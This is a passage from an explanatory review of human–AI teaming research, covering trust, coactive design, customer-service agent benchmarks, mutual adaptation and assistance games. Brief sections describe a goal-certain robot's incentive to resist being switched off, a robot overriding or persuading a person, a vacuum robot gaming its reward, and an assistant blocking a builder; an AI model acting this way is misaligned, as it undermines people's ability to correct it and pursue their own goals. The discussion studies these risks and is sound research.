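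Hospital units do face choices of this kind, however. Chiou cites work by Stephens and colleagues (2011) on how emergency departments deal with other units when demand rises. Some units act defensively, borrowing staff or beds before they need them without considering who else might need them. Some keep to themselves because sharing seems more trouble than it is worth. Others pool their resources, which gives the hospital more to draw on when something unexpected happens. Chiou then built a simulation of this problem in which people shared hospital staff with more and less cooperative agents.

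### Why calibrated trust is not enough

Experiments also suggest that calibration, or matching trust to a system's abilities, does not guarantee good joint performance. The National Academies committee quotes Chiou and John Lee's interpretation of three studies with conflicting results, by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), Merritt and colleagues (2015) and Zhang and colleagues (2020). Chiou and Lee add that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same items.

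Suppose a doctor and an AI system each classify 80 of 100 skin photographs correctly. If they get the same 20 wrong, the doctor gains nothing by knowing when to trust the AI, because both answers are wrong on those 20. If their errors never overlap, a doctor who always knew which answer to believe could get all 100 right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about four photographs, so that doctor could get at most about 96 right.

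People can also sensibly rely on a system that is worse at the task than they are. The doctor might read photographs better than the AI and still leave the routine ones to it, if that frees an afternoon for patients who need surgery. That would be too much trust in the AI if reading photographs were the doctor's only work, but it is about right for the whole day's work.

These cases are good evidence that calibration is not enough, but weaker evidence that responsivity is what's missing. A doctor and an AI that misjudge the same photographs need a second opinion from someone who errs on different ones. An AI that adapted closely to the doctor might even share more of the doctor's mistakes.

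### Trusting as a continuing process

Calibrating trust to a machine's capability works best when that capability is fixed. If the AI on the two wards also plays tit for tat, it has no fixed capability, because what it does tomorrow depends on what the charge nurse does today. A charge nurse who expects the AI to keep its nurse will keep theirs too, and the AI's next move will confirm the expectation. Lee and See wanted trust to be appropriate to the machine. Chiou and John Lee instead want designers to support a process of trusting, in which each exchange lets both sides revise what they expect and what they do. The aim is this continuing revision, rather than a high level of trust or a correct level reached once and then maintained.

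Some findings about how trust changes fit this account. According to the National Academies committee, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, and trust may take time to recover. When highly reliable automation fails, people tend to split into those who trust it and those who do not, and personality differences do not explain the split well. Li found that trust also diverged among users of an unreliable system, and explained the pattern with a model in which trust at one moment influences trust at the next. Someone who starts out slightly suspicious may use the system less, see fewer of its successes, and become more suspicious. If so, a designer who measures average trust at the end of a trial will learn little about how to prevent the split.

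Psychologists call a situation a strain test when one partner can help the other only by sacrificing some of its own interests. If the AI lends its nurse when its own ward is short-staffed, it passes such a test and gives the charge nurse better grounds for trust than a month of easy exchanges could. The committee would like researchers to measure this kind of cooperation. Most measure only whether people rely on a machine or comply with it.

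It also matters why the AI let the charge nurse down. A better forecast would help if the AI kept its nurse because it forecast too many patients, but not if it did so because its designers scored it on one ward. Apologizing for a forecasting error would not address that second cause either. Li calls the first case a violation of performance-based trust and the second a violation of purpose-based trust, using categories from Lee and See's model. She argues that research on repairing trust has concentrated on competence because it assumed that the person and the machine shared a goal. To study both kinds of violation, she built a space rover exploration game in which participants invested in an AI teammate, which then decided how much power to give to the team. Based on her findings, she stresses the need to address violations of purpose-based trust.

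### From transparency to directability

If people distrust an AI system, the usual advice is to make it more transparent. The National Academies committee considers transparency important, but in 2022 it urged researchers to give equal attention to directability, the ability of each party to influence the other's behaviour. An AI that fully explained why it was keeping its nurse would be transparent, but the charge nurse would still be a nurse short after understanding the decision.

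The committee also argued that transparency can mean different things to different people in an organisation. An explanation works only if it fits what the listener already believes, so the same text may help one operator and confuse another. Some good teams also manage without explanations. People work well with dogs and other animals, for example, without sharing a language or a mental model of the task.

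The committee based its definition of directability on the work of Johnson and Bradshaw, whose coactive design method starts from how people and machines depend on each other. The committee suggested that a responsive AI might also observe and direct the people it works with, which could help with timing, balancing the workload, and giving each task to whoever is best at it. For example, the ward AI might detect that the charge nurse has been on duty for eleven hours and propose that somebody else handle the evening's requests. Many people would resent such a proposal from a machine, even though they would welcome it from a colleague.

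The committee wrote, as its opinion, that responsivity "may be a more useful concept for teaming with AI". It added that understanding whether this kind of interaction can help to align goals was perhaps more important, and left that question to future research. The committee thus presented the relational view as a promising direction when there was little evidence for or against it.

### Five criteria for a responsive machine

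The definition of responsivity alone is too general to be of much use to an engineer. Chiou and Jessica Lee tried to make it more specific in a pilot project for the US Department of Defense. Their team listed problems in people's work with machines that could affect an operator's trust, narrowed the list to 15 items, and grouped them under five criteria.

The first criterion is ability: the machine needs the information, time and equipment for its task, and should give timely notice when it lacks them. If the ward AI loses its connection to the emergency department, it should warn the charge nurse at the start of the shift that its forecast leaves out emergency patients. Ability requires more than accuracy, because a machine can be right most of the time and still give no sign of when it is likely to be wrong.

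A human-centred AI anticipates what the person needs and notices when they have missed something. For example, if the charge nurse has spent an hour with a distressed family and has not seen a request for help, the AI might send the request to the deputy. It should get better at this with experience, because knowing how someone works makes it easier to predict what they will overlook.

Collaboration means that both sides know who is doing what and the machine takes the initiative only when appropriate. The ward AI might draft the rota but leave the pairing of new and experienced nurses blank, because it has learned that the charge nurse always changes that part.

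The fourth criterion, contextualization, is that the AI should adapt to changes in its surroundings, in the feedback it receives, and in its own capabilities. For example, during a flu outbreak, it should stop planning from last month's patient numbers.

Prioritization is the rule that shared goals come first. The AI would lend its nurse when the hospital as a whole needed it to, and might also say how confident it was that this would help the hospital.

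The criteria can conflict. For example, a charge nurse may consistently prefer to keep spare staff on the ward. A human-centred AI working for the nurse would learn this preference and act on it, but the rule on prioritization would require the AI to override it when the hospital was short-staffed. A single score for responsivity would hide this conflict, so it would be better to look at each criterion separately.

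To check the list, the team searched several databases, found 2,981 different titles and judged 315 of them highly relevant. Chiou and Jessica Lee report substantial support for every criterion and no study that exposed a gap in the list, although some criteria, such as the importance of feedback, were much easier to support than others. This is mild evidence, because they describe the exercise as a confirmation review and their example search combined words like "adaptability", "trust" and "interact", which would tend to find work by researchers who already thought that adaptability mattered.

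### Whether anyone can test it

Critics say the relational view is too abstract. A useful engineering model has to make predictions that could turn out wrong, and it is hard to see what result would refute the claim that trust is relational. Chiou and Jessica Lee accept that the view needs to become more concrete. They reply that while the relational view is a way of looking at the world, responsivity is a quality of a machine, which researchers can break down into items and rate. They compare responsivity to situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, which also began as a broad idea and later influenced the design of many systems.

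The reply answers half of the objection. Rating a machine's responsivity makes the concept measurable, but the theory can be refuted only if it also predicts something, for example that the more responsive of two equally accurate systems will produce better joint performance.

Chiou and Jessica Lee knew of no instrument for measuring responsivity when they wrote. Existing questionnaires at most touch on it. One used in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) has a single item on what percentage of the time the robot was responsive, alongside items on whether it was reliable, dependable and supportive. Attig and colleagues have developed two fuller scales, one for how cooperative a partner seems during a task and one for the sense of being a team. In three studies, 409 participants played a cooperative card game, worked with a language model or used a decision-support system,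 and the scores distinguished better partners from worse ones. But the cooperativeness scale was developed from eight characteristics of a good partner, including reliability, so a high score could reflect a reliable machine as much as a responsive one.

The closest thing to a dedicated instrument is MATRIX, presented in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, workshop paper, September 2025). It has six criteria instead of five. Communication is now a separate criterion, and another, called "aligning", covers the priority of shared goals. Raters consider specific abilities, such as detecting that a person has missed relevant information. They record how beneficial each ability would be and how often it comes into play, then rate the machine from low to excellent.

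In a survey, machines scored significantly higher on a task that suited them than on one that did not. A questionnaire about competence alone would probably have given the same result, so a more informative test would compare equally competent machines that differ only in how they respond.

Lee and colleagues have designed an experiment that comes closer to this. In it, 110 people would search hundreds of news documents for signs of a terrorist threat, helped by a language model that is either high or low in responsivity. In pilot data, the more responsive version received higher scores, and the scores varied less. Raters' answers were also easier to interpret when the questions referred to the particular machine and task. However, the pilot also produced evidence that people were copying and pasting responses. If they were pasting the model's answers into their reports, they had little chance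 to notice how well it adapted to them.

The experiment is also meant to show how responsivity relates to performance and to trust, but the team had no results to report on either question at the workshop. The team does not appear to have published a completed validation of MATRIX since.

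## How person and AI observe, direct and adapt to each other

A questionnaire can measure how well a machine adapts to people, but engineers also need to know what to build. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method for this, developed for robots working with human operators. Designers first work out how each party's work depends on the other's, then use that to derive what each party has to see, anticipate and influence.

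### Working out what each side needs

Some dependence is unavoidable, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Other dependence is optional, because one party could manage alone but does better with help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. In the experience of Johnson and colleagues, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle the optional kind.

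Help can also create new needs. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get around safely, but then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

The method groups these needs into observability, predictability and directability. Observability is how well the person and the AI can each see the other's state, knowledge and intentions. Predictability is how well each can anticipate what the other will do. Directability is how much each can influence the other, through hints and warnings as well as commands. Designers should aim for just enough of all three.

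Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one, which a person could judge from a picture. The person had to see the obstacle (observability), the person's answer had to change what the robot did next (directability), and the robot had to ask reliably before driving on (predictability). Fong's robot sent a photograph and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

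### An interdependence table for a budget

Designers fill in an interdependence analysis table to find such relationships in a larger task. They divide the task into steps, list what each step requires, and compare ways of sharing each step. In each arrangement, one party performs the step and the others may support it.

Colours show what each party can contribute. A performer is green if it can do the step reliably, yellow if it can do the step but not reliably, orange if it has only some of the necessary ability, and red if it has none. A supporter is green if its help would make the work more efficient, yellow if its help would make the work more reliable, orange if the performer cannot manage without its help, and red if it cannot help.

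Suppose the manager of a small theatre and an AI agent have to cut $40,000 from next year's budget. The agent can read the accounts and edit the budget spreadsheet. Their table might look like this:

| Step and what it requires | Agent performs | Manager supports | Manager performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort last year's spending (accounts, knowledge of suppliers) | Yellow: misfiles some invoices | Yellow: recognises the suppliers | Green: can do it in two days | Green: does a first sort in minutes |
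| Choose the cuts (costs, contracts, promises to staff) | Orange: does not know about the promises | Orange: knows what the theatre promised | Yellow: may forget a contract | Yellow: finds contracts in the files |
| Recalculate the totals (arithmetic) | Green: can do it | Red: has nothing to add | Yellow: makes occasional slips | Yellow: checks the sums |
| Get department heads to agree (authority, personal trust) | Red: has no authority | Not applicable | Green: can do it | Green: drafts the case for each head |

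If the agent is to choose the cuts with the manager's support, it has to show the manager the proposed cuts and its reasons before changing the spreadsheet. The manager also needs a way to reject a cut and have the agent find the money elsewhere. The agent has to pause before every change, so that the manager doesn't have to keep checking the spreadsheet for unexpected ones.

The person also has to give the agent information. If the manager promised the costume department last spring that its budget was safe, the agent can respect that promise only if it can find out about it, for example by asking a few questions at the start or reading the manager's notes. Once the manager has written down all the promises, the agent's orange entry might turn yellow, and the two would need to talk less.

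The red entry under "Manager supports" is also useful, because an agent that asked the manager to approve every total would take up time without bringing their goals closer together.

The table records who can do what, but not what each party wants. Johnson and colleagues mention negotiating goals as one way the parties might direct each other, but their analysis begins with a task that is already defined. If the manager decides halfway through to raise ticket prices instead of cutting costs, the agent may learn of the change through the channels the table helped to create, but the table will be out of date.

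### The pathways in a system that only reports

If the theatre had instead bought software that emails the manager a monthly list of overspent categories, most of the pathways between the manager and the software would be missing.

| Pathway | What travels along it | In software that only reports |
|---|---|---|
| Person observes AI | Plans, progress, doubts | The finished list |
| Person directs AI | Instructions, corrections, vetoes | Nothing |
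| AI observes person | Words, edits, choices | Nothing |
| AI directs person | Questions, warnings, instructions | The list, as a kind of warning |
| Each adapts to the other | Experience of earlier rounds | Only the manager adapts |

A human-in-the-loop version would add an approval button, giving the manager some control over the result. But a bare rejection does not show whether the cut was too large, badly timed or in the wrong department. The adaptation is also one-sided, as in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, where students adjusted to an alarm that never adapted to them.

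*Socioduality* defines interactivity strictly. Its minimum test is three consecutive moves, in which the second depends on the first and the third on the second. For example, the manager asks for savings on travel, the agent proposes cancelling a tour, and the manager replies that a grant pays for the tour. If the manager had instead sent the next request on a prepared list, the exchange would fail the test, even though messages went both ways. Passing the test does not mean that the goals converged, since the goals of people and machines can also move further apart as they respond to each other.

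### The person observes and directs the AI

Johnson's team applied coactive design in a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a tap.

Operators struggle to judge where a robot's arm can reach. Before the real arm moved, the team's software therefore displayed a virtual arm in the position the robot had calculated, coloured green if the robot could reach it and red if it could not. A budget agent could similarly show the manager a draft of the spreadsheet with every changed cell marked. The manager could then see the cut to costumes and object before the costume department heard of it.

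The display could also expose the robot's mistakes. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one in the video, and when the robot lost track of its position, the two drifted apart. The operator then dragged the virtual hose back into place, which corrected the robot's estimate of its position. The operator made 34 such adjustments over five runs. A draft budget would also need a way to expose the agent's mistakes, because a list of proposed cuts can look sensible even if the agent has misread what one category contains.

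The team learned the value of directability when it tried to automate picking up the hose. At first it recorded a successful attempt as a script, which the robot replayed from start to finish. This often failed because the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then had the robot play the script one step at a time and show each move in advance. The operator could now foresee a bad grasp, but had to abandon the attempt and record a new script.

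In the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip any step. During the contest, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

Delays and incomplete controls can limit how well a person directs a robot. With a half-second delay, the operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance, so the team focused on building a reliable walking program instead. Moving the virtual arm was convenient, and the operator gave 99% of arm commands that way, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without the older controls for individual joints.

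The team won with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up scored 39. That is weak evidence for the method, since the winners may also have had better engineers or a better walking program. The history of the script is more informative, because the main change between versions was how much the operator could see and do. It is still the team's account of its own method, though. The robot and operator also had the same goal, which was to attach a hose to a tap. By contrast, when the theatre manager restores the costume budget, this both fixes the spreadsheet and gives the agent some evidence of what the manager cares about.

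### The AI observes the person

An agent can learn about a person from requests, edits, choices and pauses, if it has access to them and keeps a record. If a manager reverses every cut it proposes to a youth programme, the agent can stop proposing such cuts without waiting for an instruction. But it can't tell from the edits alone whether the manager values the programme for itself or is only protecting a grant that ends in June.

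*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a person using a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Pushing the joystick straight ahead could mean either bottle, and people sometimes overshoot or push the wrong way by mistake. The robot therefore gives each bottle a probability and revises the probabilities after every joystick movement.

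Observation can also work better for some people than for others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play online shoppers and get an AI agent to change or return their orders. The tasks came from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent, the 2024 model GPT-4o, succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

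Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The experiment does not show where the conversations went wrong. Still, an agent that understands some customers less well will also have a poorer idea of what they want.

### The AI directs the person

Sometimes the person has to act because the AI cannot. The budget agent might ask the manager to phone the landlord about the rent, or to find out whether a department head will accept a smaller cut. The agent then depends on the manager to understand the request, carry it out and report the result correctly.

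*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. In the original τ-bench, only the agent could act on the shop's or airline's records, and the customer just supplied information. The new test adds phone repairs, in which the agent and the customer each control part of the problem. The agent has 13 tools for looking up and changing a customer's account. The customer, played by a language model, has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone.

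Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data. The agent can switch on roaming in the account, but only the customer can see that airplane mode is on and turn it off. Formally, this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which two players act in turn, each sees only part of the situation, and both share one score. The score depends only on whether the phone works at the end. A program combined smaller faults into 2,285 such problems, and the researchers selected 114 for the test.

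In the first results, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone problems, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To find out how much harder working with a customer made the problems, Barres and colleagues gave two of the agents a written description of each problem and control of both sets of tools. Having to guide a customer instead of acting alone lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. The gap was smaller on problems that needed many steps, because the agents often failed those even when acting alone.

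In another version, the agents received the full list of correct actions and only had to get the customer to do the customer's share. Both agents did better, and o4-mini improved more. So the task was hard partly because the agents had to work out the repair and partly because they had to get someone else to carry it out.

Agents now get nearly perfect scores on this test. In November 2026, the top three scores in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a ranking by a company that evaluates AI models, were 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. The early drop of 18 to 25 points therefore describes 2025 models and is no longer a general limit on AI.

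However, the simulated customers are easier to guide than many real ones. They are instructed to use the phone only when the agent asks. Some play a patient office administrator, and others a retired librarian easily flustered by technical terms. But Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a beginner, which a good adviser has to notice and bridge.

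In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People wrote shorter messages, gave less information at once and were more likely to blame the agent. About 15% of their messages were polite, compared with 49% of those from a customer played by GPT-4o.

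Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers made moderately hard tasks look too easy for the agent and the hardest tasks look too difficult. In both experiments, the customer only had to talk. The gap between simulated and real customers might be larger when the customer also has to find a setting on a phone.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the automatic score was a poor guide to whether the participants, who were playing customers, thought they had got what they wanted. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the test marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. They may have cared less about the details than real customers would. Even so, a near-perfect score against a fixed answer does not guarantee that the customer would be satisfied.

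Speech makes guidance harder. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes phone calls with background noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks in these calls, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. If an agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it cannot verify the caller's identity, and the rest of the call usually fails.

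### Adapting to each other over repeated rounds

People and machines that work together repeatedly can also change their habits. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes three arrangements, in which the robot adapts, the person adapts, or both do. Each party has a reward function, a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is for that party.

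If only the robot adapts, it adopts the person's reward function as its own and has to learn that function. One method, borrowed from the training of human teams, is to swap roles. The person first does their usual job while the robot watches, then does the robot's job to show it how they want it done. In experiments, this made the work more fluent and increased people's trust in the robot. The theatre manager could do much the same by choosing one department's cuts personally and letting the agent study them.

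It makes sense for the person to adapt when the robot has information the person lacks, for example that one of two bottles is too heavy to lift safely. The robot then keeps its own reward function and acts to lead the person to a better plan. In one version of the model, it may even fail on purpose to teach the person.

In mutual adaptation, the robot has to find out how willing the person is to change. The model represents this willingness as the probability, *α*, that the person switches to the robot's plan when they see that it differs from their own. They judge the robot's plan only from its last few actions, because people do not remember or analyse everything. The robot starts without knowing *α* and estimates it from how the person responds.

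Some tasks give the robot a reason to compromise. If a person and a robot carry a table and pull in opposite directions with equal force, the table doesn't move, so the robot has to give way to a stubborn partner to finish the job. But in the joystick task, only the robot moves the arm, so a robot rewarded only for choosing the better bottle would ignore the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for each step on which the two disagree.

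Suppose the better bottle is worth 20 points, the person's choice is worth 10, and the robot needs ten steps to reach either. Each step of disagreement costs 2 points. If the robot heads for the better bottle from the start, and the person can see at once where it is going, the expected number of steps in disagreement is:

(1 − (1 − *α*)^10) / *α*

For a flexible person with *α* = 0.5, this is about 2 steps. The robot can expect 20 − 4 = 16 points, more than the 10 it would get by following the person, so it should insist. For someone with *α* = 0.1, it is about 6.5 steps, which leaves only 7 points, so the robot should go to the person's bottle. Since *α* is unknown at first, the robot may begin by moving straight ahead, towards neither bottle, to see whether the person adjusts.

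Fifty-one people tried the system by clearing a table with a robot arm. Pairs in which the person and robot adapted to each other performed better than pairs in which the robot always followed the person, and people trusted the two robots about equally. A robot that always went for the better bottle necessarily performed best, but people trusted it less.

This is good evidence that a robot can often change people's plans without losing their trust. It is weaker evidence about goal alignment, because the researchers decided in advance which bottle was better and measured performance by that standard. Someone who wants a clear table may be glad to learn that one bottle is safer to lift. But the theatre manager and the agent could disagree about whether touring matters more than costumes, and no fact in the accounts would settle that. If the agent persuaded the manager, it might raise its own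 score while the manager lost something they valued.

The designers also choose the size of the penalty. If the penalty were 1 point per step of disagreement instead of 2, overruling the person with *α* = 0.1 would earn the robot in the example an average of 13.5 points, and the robot would no longer give way.

Researchers have studied much less how a person and an AI system adapt to each other over months, as a manager and an agent might over several rounds of budgeting. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. Most examined how people and agents divide tasks and learn to coordinate, and few looked at how a team improves over the long term.

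## The case for treating the person's goal as unknown

In the experiments with the two bottles, the researchers decided which bottle was better and built the answer into the robot's reward. Other researchers think a machine should not start with such an answer. Designers who write down a goal for an AI system tend to leave something out, and a capable system will then pursue the faulty goal very well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

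One proposal is to give the machine a single fixed aim, getting the person what they want, and have it treat the details of what they want as unknown. The machine then has to learn those details from what the person says, does and corrects.

### The assistance game

Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game. Its original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for working out people's goals from their behaviour. The game has two players, a person and a robot, which can stand for any AI system. The table lists its main parts, with an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a person and a robot make office supplies.

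| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and which round it is |
| *A^H*, *A^R* | The actions open to the person and to the robot | The person can make two items. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | New items join the stock |
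| *Θ* | The possible values of *θ*, which describes what the person wants and which only the person can see | From 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter) |
| *R* | The reward, which both players share and which depends on *θ* | *θ* for each paperclip and 1 − *θ* for each staple |
| *P_0* | The starting probabilities of the states and of *θ*, which both players know | Every value of *θ* is equally likely |

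A discount factor, *γ*, sets how much later rewards count.

A robot can share a person's reward without copying the person's desires. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that this person wants coffee, without starting to pursue coffee for itself.

The robot's belief is the probability it gives to each value of *θ*. Each time the person acts, the robot multiplies the old probability of each value by the chance that someone with that value would have acted this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only this belief and the present state, without storing the rest of the history.

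Suppose the person slightly prefers staples, with *θ* = 0.49, and goes first. Two staples are worth 1.02 to this person, and one of each is worth 1. If people always make whatever is worth most to them at that moment, the robot will see two staples and can conclude only that *θ* is below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25, so it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. But if the person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot will conclude that *θ* is 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

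People in this game therefore have a reason to teach, even if they give up a little to do it, and a robot that ignores this will misread their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how the robot should update its belief depends on the person's whole way of choosing actions. Two staples from someone who is teaching are evidence of a stronger preference than two staples from someone who isn't. So the robot needs a model of how this person behaves, and if the model is wrong, the robot will learn the wrong goal even from good evidence.

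### Why an unsure machine accepts correction

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that uncertainty about the goal can reverse this. Their robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and give the person a chance to stop it.

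Suppose the robot calculates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Going ahead is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4 on average. If the robot announces the plan first, and the person can tell a good plan from a bad one, they will switch the robot off before it carries out a bad plan, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone, even without a rule requiring obedience.

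More generally, let *U* be the plan's value to the person and *π*(*U*) the probability that the person lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is:

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The first term is the average value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better of the other two options.

The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the example, it is worth only 0.2 at 99% certainty and nothing at 100%. It also depends on the person's judgement. If the robot is 80% sure of its plan, it should defer to someone who is wrong up to a third of the time. At 99%, it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should drive safely to the school, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

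The robot also has to treat the person's decision as evidence about its goal. If it could learn nothing more about that goal, it might as well act on its best estimate, however unsure it was. It therefore has no reason to wait for the person's decision if its designers model the person at the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike.

This is a good argument for building uncertainty into a machine, but the uncertainty protects people only if the machine still has it when it should defer to them. A robot that is certain of the wrong goal, or that underestimates people's judgment, has no more reason to defer than one that is certain of the right goal.

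### Acting, asking or waiting

Asking about a person's goal beforehand is often less trouble than correcting a mistake afterward. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a rule for deciding when a system should act on its guess about a user's goal, when it should ask, and when it should do nothing. Horvitz tested his ideas on LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming emails and helped people schedule meetings.

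Suppose an email proposes a meeting, and *p* is the probability that the user wants it in the calendar. If the user does, booking it is worth 10. If not, booking it costs 20, because somebody has to apologise and cancel. Waiting is worth 0. A question costs 2 in lost attention but settles the matter. The average values are:

- Act: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Ask: 10*p* − 2
- Wait: 0

The assistant's best choice is to wait when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is above 0.9.

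Evidence moves the assistant from one range to another. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user wants the meeting. It then finds a clue, such as a reply that begins "Sounds good", that is four times as likely if the user wants the meeting as if they don't. The odds go from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, and the assistant should still ask. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, so the assistant should book the meeting.

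LookOut got its probabilities from a text classifier, which its developers first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier kept learning from each user's actions. If LookOut could not tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user, since Horvitz preferred a system that did less but did it correctly. If the user ignored its question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

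The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry and needs help, doing nothing does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls. If the penalty for asking a question were 7 instead of 2, asking would never be the best choice in the example, and the assistant should act whenever *p* was above two-thirds.

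The rule treats each question separately, but the tenth interruption in a morning is probably worse than the first. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that asking is no use if the person lacks the time or background to answer. They consider a personal assistant that might reasonably move a routine appointment on its own but should not cancel an important meeting.

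How bad a wrong booking is depends on what the user cares about, which is what the assistant is trying to find out. LookOut came with default values for such outcomes and let users change them. That was workable for one kind of decision, but few people would fill in a table of values for everything a modern assistant can do.

### Helping people build in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that people act with perfect rationality. Even so, most experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as which gemstones to collect.

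In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for every mistake.

An assistant trained with a standard method, learning by trial and error from the points alone, did almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. It became slightly more useful when the team rewarded it only for its own blocks. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could give an assistant an incentive to stop the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

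AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network takes in everything the players have done so far and estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the grid. It also predicts the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

Training also required a simulated builder. Simulations that planned only to score points built much faster than people do, and those that only imitated recordings of five people built too slowly. The team combined planning with imitation, and the resulting simulation built at close to the speed of real players.

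Working alone, this simulated builder took 245 building actions and finished 90% of the house on average. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 actions and finished 93%, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to predict builders' moves and then to imitate an expert helper saved the builder only four actions.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its ability to learn from corrections impressed participants. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones without being told.

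The experiment is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from ordinary actions. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat other kinds of training, because the imitating assistant had few recordings of expert help to learn from. Participants also knew exactly what they wanted, since the game displayed the finished house as a transparent blueprint and each had already built it once for practice.

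### Rewarding a reply for where it leads

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with messages as the actions and a hidden description of the user's task as the goal. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had already built something close to this in *CollabLLM*, although their system has no explicit estimate of what the user wants.

Developers commonly train language models by rewarding each reply on its own. A clarifying question scores badly under that system, because it contains no answer. CollabLLM's training instead rewards a reply according to how the conversation is likely to turn out. If *m* is the reply and *g* the user's hidden goal, the reward is:

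MR(*m*) = E[*R**(whole conversation | *g*)]

A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply, which gives an estimate of this average. The score *R** combines success at the task with a rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Otherwise, a model could ask endless questions without lowering its score.

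In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote a function that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. CollabLLM first asked about such choices, and its final code passed every test.

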